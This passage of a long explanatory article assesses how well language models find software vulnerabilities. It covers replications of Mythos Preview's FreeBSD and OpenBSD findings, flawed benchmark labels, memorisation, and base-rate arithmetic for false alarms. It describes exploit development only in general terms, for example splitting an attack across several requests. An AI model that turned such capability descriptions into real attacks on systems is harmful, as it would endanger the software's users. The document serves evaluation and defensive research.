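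The models varied widely around the average. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged both versions every time, so their flags had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no information about whether the code was patched. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs, but only three were on the patched version. That is too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms, since a model with a 30% false alarm rate would get all three right about a third of the time.

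The most common false argument was that the length could be negative and so pass the new check. In FreeBSD the length is an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. Models that had correctly explained a real flaw could therefore give an equally technical explanation of a nonexistent one. Fort suspects that the prompt partly caused the perfect detection rate by encouraging models to look for vulnerabilities. Praetorian, a security company that has written about using AI on the FreeBSD kernel, warns that models without a way to check their guesses often confidently report flaws that do not exist.

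Still, two thirds probably far overestimates the false alarm rate on ordinary code. The patched version still contains the risky copying operation and differs from the vulnerable version by a single check. It resembles the healthy person in the earlier example whose blood glucose of 6.9 is just below the threshold for diabetes. Most functions in an operating system are further from being vulnerable. The models judged the code safe less often than they flagged it, but those judgments were more informative because all six were about the patched version.

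Fort's original article included one other hard negative, a short Java program that looks open to a common database attack but discards the user's input. Several small models recognised that it was safe, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. Good specificity on one hard negative is evidently a poor predictor of specificity on another. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on the FreeBSD pair, wrongly called the Java program critically vulnerable. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the patched FreeBSD function every time, correctly judged the Java program safe.

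### One file instead of one function

Ten days after the announcement, the code-scanning company Semgrep tested how well models could find the vulnerable function within its file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, then the vulnerable function alone, with eight runs per model in each condition. The table shows how often each model named the right FreeBSD function as its main finding.

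| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 or 4 of 8 |

Semgrep's summary and its list of individual runs give different results for DeepSeek R1. Overall, the models went from 2 successes in 40 runs to at least 34.

Some of this jump comes from the scoring. When a prompt contains only one function, almost any report of a vulnerability will name the right function. Semgrep scored all eight of Gemini's answers on the isolated function as naming the function but not the mechanism, so they are weak evidence that Gemini understood the flaw. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, however, gave part of the mechanism every time.

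The whole-file scores, however, may be too harsh. In seven of its eight runs on the file, Opus 4.6 named the right function, but only after reporting a different bug. An evaluator who accepted any correct finding would have given it 7 out of 8 instead of 0. Whether that rule is better depends on how many wrong findings a reviewer would also have to read.

Semgrep also describes its prompt as "find the vulnerability in this file", which presupposes that there is one. In a real search, most files contain no such flaw, and a useful model must be able to report that it found none. Semgrep tested only files that contained a vulnerability, so the experiment measures how well a model picks out the vulnerable function when it has been told that there is one.

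On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in 0 of 8 runs when given the file and 8 of 8 when given the function, while Gemini failed every run in both conditions. Semgrep scored these answers on three components of the flaw. One, abbreviated "w", appears to be the wraparound of the numbers, and only 4 of the 40 function-level runs included it. Fort's prompt had told the models to consider wraparound, so the hint probably helped a good deal.

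Summaries soon overstated both sides' results. Semgrep's headline finding was that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", but GPT-5.4 twice named the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism when given only the file. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* goes further and reports that the models mostly failed even when Semgrep gave them the function. In fact, they mostly succeeded when given the FreeBSD function.

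### Scanning the whole kernel

In response to the complaint about isolated functions, Fort argued that a well-designed system narrows the search itself, so the model inside it sees a small piece of relevant code, and that both Anthropic's and AISLE's systems work this way. If so, the isolated-function test is a fair test of one component of such a system.

AISLE tested this claim with a deliberately simple scanner that puts every file through the same three steps. According to AISLE's *Nano-analyzer* documentation, a model first writes a briefing on the file, including where untrusted data enters and how large the buffers are. The model then uses the briefing to look for bugs in each function. Finally, a model acting as a sceptical reviewer challenges each finding over several rounds, and can search the rest of the code for evidence, before an arbiter decides.

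AISLE ran this on about 35,000 files (7.5 million lines) of the FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings passed the automated review. AISLE sorted them by confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40 more closely. Some were real bugs that nobody had reported. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file server confirmed one of them, a missing fix from 2017 in the same authentication code as the Mythos flaw. Another was a memory error about 26 years old. AISLE could trigger it in a test, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating it.

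AISLE put the API cost of all its scans and tests, including this whole-codebase search, at under $100. It did not report how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and the others remain unchecked. AISLE also scanned OpenBSD and reported candidate bugs, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE did not claim to have found the flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered there.

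Before the kernel scan, AISLE had tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, using six models with three runs each. The scanner reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and in 1 of 18 on the patched file, a likelihood ratio of 13. Three of the models had also taken part in Fort's patched-twin test, which allows a closer comparison:

| Same three models | Flagged the original | Flagged the patched version | Likelihood ratio |
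|---|---|---|---|
| Given the function | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2.25 |
| Inside the scanner, given the file | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 6 |

The scanner's flags were more informative, but it missed the flaw in a third of the runs. The second row also looks somewhat better than it should, because AISLE counted only reports of this flaw and left out any other false alarms in the patched file.

GPT-5.4 detected the flaw in all three of its runs inside the scanner, but named the function first in only 2 of Semgrep's 8 runs. Several differences could explain this. The scanner's briefing supplies much of the context that Fort had written by hand, and checking a file function by function resembles running a series of isolated-function tests. The scanner's prompts also include examples of the same kind of memory error as the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE gave credit if the flaw appeared anywhere among the findings, while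 Semgrep required it to be the main finding. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

AISLE's other checks are also affected by selection. AISLE tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws it had discovered earlier, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful. It then reported detailed results for one flaw, which it chose because the scanner detected it most reliably. AISLE also gave all six models the file containing the 26-year-old memory error, and they detected the error in 17 of 19 runs. But this error was in the test because GPT-5.4-nano had already found it, so it was likely to be easy for the others too.

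### Four stages of the task

Fort describes AI security work as a pipeline of separate tasks, four of which matter for judging what these tests measured: search (deciding which code to examine), recognition (seeing what is wrong with that code), triage (separating real findings from false ones and judging how serious they are), and exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack). *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), a later test on whole repositories, also separates judging already selected code from working out which code to select.

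| Test | Search | Recognition | Triage | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, FreeBSD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fort, isolated function | No | Yes | No | Discussed only |
| Fort, patched twin | No | Yes | In part | No |
| Semgrep, whole file | Within one file | Yes | No | No |
| AISLE, kernel scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, with outside review | No |

"Discussed only" refers to follow-up questions in which Fort described FreeBSD's defences and asked the models how an attacker could get past them. The models explained the general technique well. Fort then told them that the full attack was too long for the 304 available bytes. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the attack across several requests. None of the models proposed that, although some suggested other approaches that Fort found plausible. Nobody ran any of the proposed attacks, and Fort acknowledged that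 exploitation may depend more on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also saw the biggest change in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues gave models flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This test also used known positives, but that matters less here because writing an exploit starts from a known flaw anyway. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried them most in internal testing. Cloudflare, which had early access to Mythos Preview, found that other frontier models in the same setup discovered many of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into an attack.

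In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and came to a similar view. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was much less sure about discovery. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose steeply after the launch, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

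Cheap models' success at recognition does not contradict Anthropic's main claim, which also covered exploitation, but it makes it harder to argue that recognising flaws like the FreeBSD one required Mythos Preview.

### Interests and sample sizes

Almost everyone who published these tests had something to sell. Anthropic sells Mythos. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities using whichever model the customer prefers. Its product page, *The Sovereign AI Vulnerability Management Platform*, advertises discovery ten times as cost-efficient as with Mythos. Fort's conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model suits that business. Semgrep concluded that models do best when conventional software first picks out promising code, and admitted that this was "not unwelcome" to a company that makes such software. AISLE published its transcripts and Semgrep published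 its run-by-run scores, so outsiders can at least check the interpretation.

The small samples are a more serious problem. The six models detected the flaw in all 18 runs, but every run used the same function. The results show how consistently the models recognise one buffer overflow, but not what share of vulnerabilities they would recognise, because the sample contains only one. The much worse OpenBSD results suggest that this share varies greatly with the kind of flaw.

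### Later replications

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by the security vendor Vidoc Security, describes a test in which Vidoc chose the file, let the model divide it into chunks, and assigned a separate agent to each chunk. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, but GPT-5.4 never did. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so dividing up the file probably helps a great deal.

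Vidoc Security's published prompt for FreeBSD covers chunk 30 of 42, which consists of exactly the vulnerable function. The model had therefore recreated the isolated-function test without a person choosing the function. Vidoc did not report what the agents flagged in the other 41 chunks, so we cannot tell whether a reviewer would have received just one good report or dozens of bad ones as well.

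The models did far worse in an academic replication in May. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had publicly linked to Mythos Preview or that they could trace to it with high confidence. They gave each model the right file, tools for reading the code, and three attempts at each flaw. A person compared each answer with the actual patch. Only 6 of the 54 attempts identified the intended flaw.

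| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, stale buffer | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Three others | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The second column may not show results for Opus 4.7, because the model identifier listed in the paper appears to belong to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. GPT-5.5 also found one of the three other flaws while looking for a different one in the same file. David and Gervais recorded that finding separately.

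Kimi K2 shows the sharpest contrast between results with the isolated function and results with whole files. In Fort's isolated-function experiments, a model of that name recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time and earned an A- on OpenBSD. When Kimi K2 was given the files, it submitted 21 candidate findings over 18 attempts, and none was the intended flaw. On FreeBSD it kept proposing other problems in the same authentication code. David and Gervais saw this pattern in all three models, which tended to settle early on a plausible candidate and miss the intended flaw.

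David and Gervais limited each attempt to 20 turns and 15 minutes per stage, while Anthropic ran about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD alone, so the low scores do not show that these models would fail in a larger search. Because every file contained a known flaw, David and Gervais ask future researchers to add matched negatives, which are clean versions of the code.

Other systems have continued to recover individual Mythos findings. *Code-Augur* (2026), a bug-finding agent, running on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. It took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39, but these figures are for a success on a flaw that was already known.

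In August, Semgrep ran a larger test on four whole codebases, using access-control flaws instead of memory errors. According to *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws, fewer than most of the other models. But Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, and the number of flaws a model found depended heavily on the system around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found 6.5 times as many flaws with its best system as with its worst.

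## How scores change when benchmark code is not pre-selected

The tests on the Mythos flaws covered only a handful of vulnerabilities. Larger benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands, and they differ in how much they narrow the search for the model. Some give the model a single function, others a repository with a description of the flaw, and a few only the repository. Scores tend to fall as the model gets less help, but the older benchmarks also have many wrong labels, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

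### How a fix becomes a label

Most large vulnerability datasets start from fixing commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program's code that repair a vulnerability. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Researchers collect fixing commits from public sources such as the National Vulnerability Database, take every function that a commit changed, and label the version before the commit as vulnerable. They label the version after the commit, and the functions that the commit did not change, as non-vulnerable.

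Such a dataset includes a known flaw only if the builders can also recognise the commit that fixed it. Builders often add further conditions to keep the data clean. When Shi and colleagues built CyberGym-E2E, they dropped about half of their candidates because the message describing the fix was uninformative or the fix was mixed with unrelated changes. They then dropped more because they couldn't rebuild or properly test the code, which left 615 of roughly 2,800 candidates in the first version. These conditions favour flaws with self-contained, well-described fixes.

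The negatives are mostly code near the positives, since they come from the same commits, and the rest of the program is missing. Their labels mean only that nobody had reported a flaw in them at the time. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of the vulnerable functions in ReVeal, a popular dataset, also appeared there as non-vulnerable. This can happen when one commit leaves a function unchanged and a later commit fixes a flaw in it.

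The positive labels are often wrong too. Suppose a developer fixes a buffer overflow by adding a parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls the repaired one must now change, and the recipe labels all of them vulnerable. Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three datasets. In BigVul, changes like these explained about half of the wrong labels. The table compares their estimates with those of Ding and colleagues.

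| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Ding and colleagues | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Risse and Böhme |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 38% |
| Devign | 24% | 50% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 64% |

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), the same two researchers had earlier found that 68 of 100 Devign labels were correct. Devign's creators had spent 600 hours classifying its commits by hand, but they labelled every function changed by a fix as vulnerable. Such different estimates suggest that reviewers disagree about what makes a function vulnerable, for example when a flaw spans several functions.

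Ding and colleagues tried to correct the labels in their dataset, PrimeVul. They accepted a function as vulnerable if it was the only one that the fixing commit changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. In their own check, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. Both rules narrow the spectrum of flaws in the dataset, because they favour flaws that someone could trace to a single function.

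### Older detectors on whole codebases

Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset, Real-Vul, that includes the code around the known flaws. They extracted every function from ten projects, including the Chromium browser and the Linux kernel. The test portion has 1,110 known vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, which they call "uncertain" because some may contain unreported flaws.

They then ran four detectors on it, all neural networks trained specifically to spot vulnerabilities and much weaker than current language models. The table gives positive predictive value (called precision in these papers) and sensitivity (called recall).

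| Detector | Positive predictive value, original data | Positive predictive value, whole codebases | Sensitivity, original data | Sensitivity, whole codebases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87% | 1% | 98% | 87% |
| LineVul | 96% | 1% | 84% | 90% |
| ReVeal | 29% | 10% | 59% | 80% |
| IVDetect | 39% | 2% | 63% | 84% |

LineVul's positive predictive value fell by 95 percentage points because known vulnerabilities were rarer in the whole codebases and because its false alarm rate was higher. The two effects can be roughly separated. LineVul's scores on the original data imply that it flagged about 1% of the non-vulnerable functions. On the whole codebases, it raised 114,629 false alarms, or about 13% of the uncertain functions. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 1%, the rarity of known vulnerabilities would still have cut the positive predictive value to about 10%. The higher false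 alarm rate lowered it further, to 1%.

The rise in false alarms is surprising, since ordinary code should look less suspicious than code next to a fix. Chakraborty and colleagues examined false positives by hand and concluded that the detectors had overfitted to particular words in the code. A detector trained only on code surrounding fixes may therefore make more mistakes on ordinary code because it differs from the training data.

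The steady sensitivity may partly reflect overlap between training and test data. Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80% of BigVul, so it had probably already seen many of them. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the detectors on older Real-Vul functions, with vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions in their natural proportions, and tested them on newer ones, both LineVul and DeepWukong had a sensitivity of 0%.

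Ding and colleagues also found that F1 scores fell sharply when they tested models on PrimeVul instead of BigVul. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul after training on BigVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to 18%.

This drop has several possible causes. PrimeVul has better labels and fewer vulnerable functions, and it tests only on code newer than the training data. It also removes duplicates, whereas 13% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set are exact copies of functions in its training set. But models tested on PrimeVul still see one function at a time, taken from a commit that fixed a vulnerability, so the drop doesn't measure how hard it is to search for vulnerable code.

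### Patched twins and missing context

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* extended Devign with the patched version of each vulnerable function, giving about 13,100 pairs. Ding and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that language models have difficulty telling the two versions apart. In their own test of 564 pairs, StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in only 2% of pairs and labelled both as not vulnerable in 88%. GPT-4, then one of the leading models, did no better than random guessing, which would get a quarter of the pairs right.

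Part of the explanation may be that a function's code alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and Böhme confirmed that 152 of their 300 functions were vulnerable, but found that a reader couldn't establish this for any of the 152 from the function's own code. One of them, from a machine-learning library, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. It crashes if that number is zero, but a reader would have to look at the callers to know whether that can happen.

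They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled sound, and for 82 of them they could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable. Across both groups, the label could therefore depend on the missing context for 234 of 242 functions, or about 97%.

If a function doesn't contain the information needed to classify it, a detector that scores well must be using something else. Risse and Böhme trained a simple classifier on word counts, with no information about the order or structure of the code. It reached 63% accuracy on Devign, compared with 69% for the best published result they knew of. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the more complex detectors rely on the same shortcuts.

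A flag can be useful without meeting their strict standard of proof. "This crashes if the number is zero" is a good lead for a reviewer who can check the callers. An evaluator can also supply the missing facts in the prompt, as Fort did by telling the models that the FreeBSD function's input came from the network. But the evaluator then has to know which facts matter, which is easier when the flaw is already known.

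In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) collected 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions. To restore the missing context, they gave the main model each function with its file path and access to the repository. The main model formed hypotheses about possible flaws, and a smaller model fetched the code needed to check them. The table compares this system with the same main model given only the function.

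| Main model | Function only: flagged vulnerable / patched | Likelihood ratio | With repository: flagged vulnerable / patched | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% / 32% | 1.2 | 80% / 45% | 1.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54% / 43% | 1.3 | 59% / 38% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% / 25% | 1.7 | 53% / 28% | 1.9 |

Context helped all three models slightly. A likelihood ratio of 1.9 raises a 50% probability to about 65%. Access to the repository alone was also not enough. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explore the code without the helper, it flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions and 64% of the patched ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

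Many of the correct flags had the wrong explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 with the full system flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but its explanation matched the documented flaw in only 36 of them. For GPT-5.2, the explanation matched in 36 of 53. Another language model judged the explanations, and it agreed with two human experts on at least 94% of a sample of 50. The standard was strict, because a plausible account of a different flaw counted as wrong. A benchmark that scores only the label would count all of these flags as correct. None of the three models is at the current frontier.

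### Searching with a description in hand

A repository-level test can still give the agent a lot of information about the vulnerability. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 184 security advisories from 23 open-source projects. In the main task, the agent searches a whole repository but also receives the advisory's title and description. It must identify where an attacker's input enters the program and where the damage occurs, each to within five lines, and the path between them.

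The advisories are a narrow selection. Ji and colleagues began with 3,632 and kept only those published between November 2025 and April 2026 for projects with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. They also excluded cases where they couldn't reliably find the vulnerable version.

On the 31 advisories with the longest paths, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash run in the OpenHands agent framework, matched at least one pair of locations for 7. The same model did so for 3 when run in Claude Code. Ji and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and several sizes of Qwen3.5), so although they call their agents "frontier", the scores don't show what the leading closed models can do.

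Agents did badly even after reading a description of the flaw, in large part because of how they were scored. In 30% of the failures, the agent found the right file for at least one of the two locations but not the right line for either. Ji and colleagues also ran tests that gave the agents even more help. When told where the damage occurs, the best agent located only 19% of the entry points, and when told the entry point, the best located 30% of the places where damage occurs. So a benchmark that discloses a lot can still be hard if it requires precise evidence.

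### Searching with only a weakness class

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, or VLoc Bench, gives the model much less information. Its builders, mostly at Cisco, took 500 vulnerabilities from 290 repositories and saved the code from just before and after each fix. The model receives the repository and a generic description of one class of weakness, such as failing to neutralise user input before placing it in a web page. It can read and search the code but not run it, and it must name the files that contain the flaw or report that no file does. The builders tested 27 language models and four conventional code scanners.

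The correct files are those that the fix changed, and the score is an F1 calculated on files. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.229 with maximum reasoning effort and 0.221 at the default. Of the other general-purpose models, GLM-5.2 scored 0.186 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.152. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file. The benchmark allowed only 15 commands per task, which may have lowered the scores. It included no Anthropic models because a full run with Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost over $600.

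GPT-5.5's F1 of 0.229 measures how closely the files it named matched the files each fix changed, not the share of flaws it found. The typical fix changed three files, so a model that named only one of them would score 0.5 even if that file contained the whole flaw. According to the benchmark's breakdown of outcomes, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right files in 10% of tasks and at least one right file in 36%. Like function-level labels, file-level labels can be wrong, because a fix can change files that were never vulnerable.

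Averaged over all models, the score was 0.598 in repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes and 0.058 in those larger than 10 megabytes, though the smallest group has only 20 tasks and the largest has 223. An evaluator who draws test cases from small projects will therefore measure a much higher score than a user will see on large ones. Models also did better where a few large files held most of the code.

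The models received the same prompt with code saved after each fix, when the recorded flaw was gone and the correct response was to name no file. The table shows how often five models named any file, right or wrong. We can calculate the likelihood ratio from the published rates.

| Model | File F1 | Named a file, vulnerable version | Named a file, patched version | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
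| GPT-5.5 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 84% | 72% to 81% | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Antares-3B | 0.22 | 98% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.19 | 71% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.15 | 73% | 67% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.09 | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |

The ranges for GPT-5.5 cover its two effort settings. It reported something almost as often after the fix as before, so a report from it is very weak evidence that the recorded flaw was present. Antares-3B, a small model that the Cisco team trained for this task, almost matched GPT-5.5 at finding files. But it also reported a file in nearly every patched repository, so the first column of scores alone makes it look like a far better tool than it is.

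The test may overstate the false alarm problem for two reasons. A patched repository can contain other flaws of the same class, and a correct report of one would count as an error. The table also doesn't account for which files the model named. If the model named the right file before the fix and a different one afterwards, these ratios would understate how informative its reports were, but the published results don't include that comparison.

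Some good results on patched code come from models that did very little. GPT-5 Nano named no file in 87% of the patched repositories, but its score for finding files was only 0.024. The benchmark credits a model with correctly reporting nothing even if it ran out of commands or refused the task.

### The same flaws with and without the answer

These benchmarks use different flaws and scoring rules, so the gaps between their scores don't measure how much disclosure matters. A fairer comparison would test a model on the same flaws with different amounts of information. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, including its approximate location, and the model must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. A high CyberGym score therefore shows that a model can trigger a flaw that someone has described to it, but not that it could have found the flaw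 itself.

Shi and colleagues made the fairer comparison by extending that benchmark into CyberGym-E2E. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives a crashing input and a log showing where the crash occurred, and it has to repair the code. In the end-to-end setting, it receives only the code and build tools, so it must first find a flaw and trigger a crash. The typical codebase has about 600,000 lines. Opus 4.5 attempted the original 615 tasks, and the other models attempted all 920.

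| Model | Patched the flaw, given the crash | Found and patched any flaw | Found and patched the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The models' scores differ by only a few points when they are given the crash but differ widely when they are not, so the patch-only scores alone would miss most of the progress between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. All of these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and scores in the middle column rose so steeply between model generations that they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

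The column that best measures discovery depends on the claim. The last column counts only cases where the agent found one particular flaw, while the middle column counts any flaw that it could demonstrate with a crash and then repair. An attacker would usually be satisfied with any serious flaw, so the middle column is closer to practice. But old versions of these projects often contain several flaws, so finding one is easier than it would be in well-tested current code.

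Shi and colleagues define the end-to-end setting as withholding all information about the flaw, but their account of a typical successful run begins with the agent reading a description of the vulnerability. Some runs may therefore have included a description. If so, the true gap would be larger than the table shows.

The next table lists the tests by how much of the answer they reveal, from most to least. The order is approximate because a description of a flaw can be more or less helpful than the name of the file that contains it.

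| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E, patch-only (Shi and colleagues) | Repository, crashing input and crash log | A working repair |
| PrimeVul (Ding and colleagues) | One function | A label: vulnerable or not |
| VulnPatchPairs (*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*) | One function, before or after its fix | A label |
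| RepoPairBench (Sun and Meng) | One function, its file path and the repository | A label |
| VulnGym, main task (Ji and colleagues) | Repository and the text of the advisory | Two exact locations and the path between them |
| CyberGym | Repository and a description of the flaw | An input that causes a crash |
| VLoc Bench (*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*) | Repository and a class of weakness | The affected files, or a report of none |
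| Real-Vul (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Every function in ten projects, in turn | A label for each |
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end (Shi and colleagues) | Repository and build tools | A crash and a working repair |

Even the last row uses only codebases with a recorded flaw, so an agent that searches long enough has something to find.

### Did the models remember the answers?

Models may also do well on public benchmarks because they saw the flaw or its fix in training. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, compared how models did on 100 flaws from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial product whose code is private. They gave each model the complete files that the developers later repaired and asked which methods needed fixing.

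The five models, all long superseded, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, sensitivity fell from 67% on the open-source flaws to 45% on the private ones, and positive predictive value fell from 56% to 34%. All five models did worse on the private code by every measure, though none of Gemini's differences was statistically significant.

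The difference in scores could come from models remembering public code from their training data, or from a change in the spectrum of flaws. The private flaws all come from one product and one development team, and they may be harder for reasons unrelated to training data. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier. The comparison shows that a score on public code may not carry over to private code, but it can't establish the cause.

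A more direct check is to compare flaws published before and after a model's training data ends. Dozono and colleagues found somewhat lower F1 scores on the newer open-source flaws for all five models, but they had only 19 such flaws, and the drop was statistically significant only for o3-mini. The vulnerable code may also have been public, and in the training data, long before anyone reported the flaw.

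Shi and colleagues ran the same kind of check on CyberGym-E2E and found no significant difference between older and newer flaws. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of the older flaws and 13.0% of the newer ones, a gap that could reflect chance or a real effect. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% and 18.8%. For Opus 4.5, at least, any help from memory was far smaller than the help from seeing the crash, which raised its success rate from 19% to 82%.

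## How rarity turns accurate detection into mostly false alarms

When Chakraborty and colleagues ran the detector LineVul on whole codebases, only 1% of its flags pointed to known vulnerabilities, partly because these were rare. Rarity lowers the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of any detector that sometimes raises false alarms, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

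### The formula

Suppose a test examines N units. Of these, N × prevalence are truly positive, and the test flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are negative, and the test wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. N cancels out when we divide the correct flags by all the flags:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

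Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives the same result in the form of odds:

odds that a flag is correct = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The first factor is the prior odds and the second is the likelihood ratio.

A hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. On a benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and sound files, the prior odds are 1, so the odds that a flag is correct are 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Now suppose the detector is run on 35,000 files, about as many as AISLE scanned in the FreeBSD kernel, and 35 of them are faulty.

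| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 1,748 | 1,780 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 33,217 | 33,220 |
| Total | 35 | 34,965 | 35,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 32/1,780, or about 1.8%. In odds form, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 18 gives 18 to 999.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help. Even perfect sensitivity would leave the positive predictive value at only 2.0%, but halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 3.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only about 32 false alarms in 34,965 sound files, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%. To be 95% confident that the detector is this specific, an evaluator would need to test it on about 3,300 sound files, even if it raised no false alarms.

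Medical tests involve the same trade-off. In *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. One was 7 percentage points more sensitive and 13 points less specific than the other. Switching to the more sensitive test would produce about 38 extra false positives for each extra true positive in the United States, where about 5% of people were infected, but only 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where 55% were infected.

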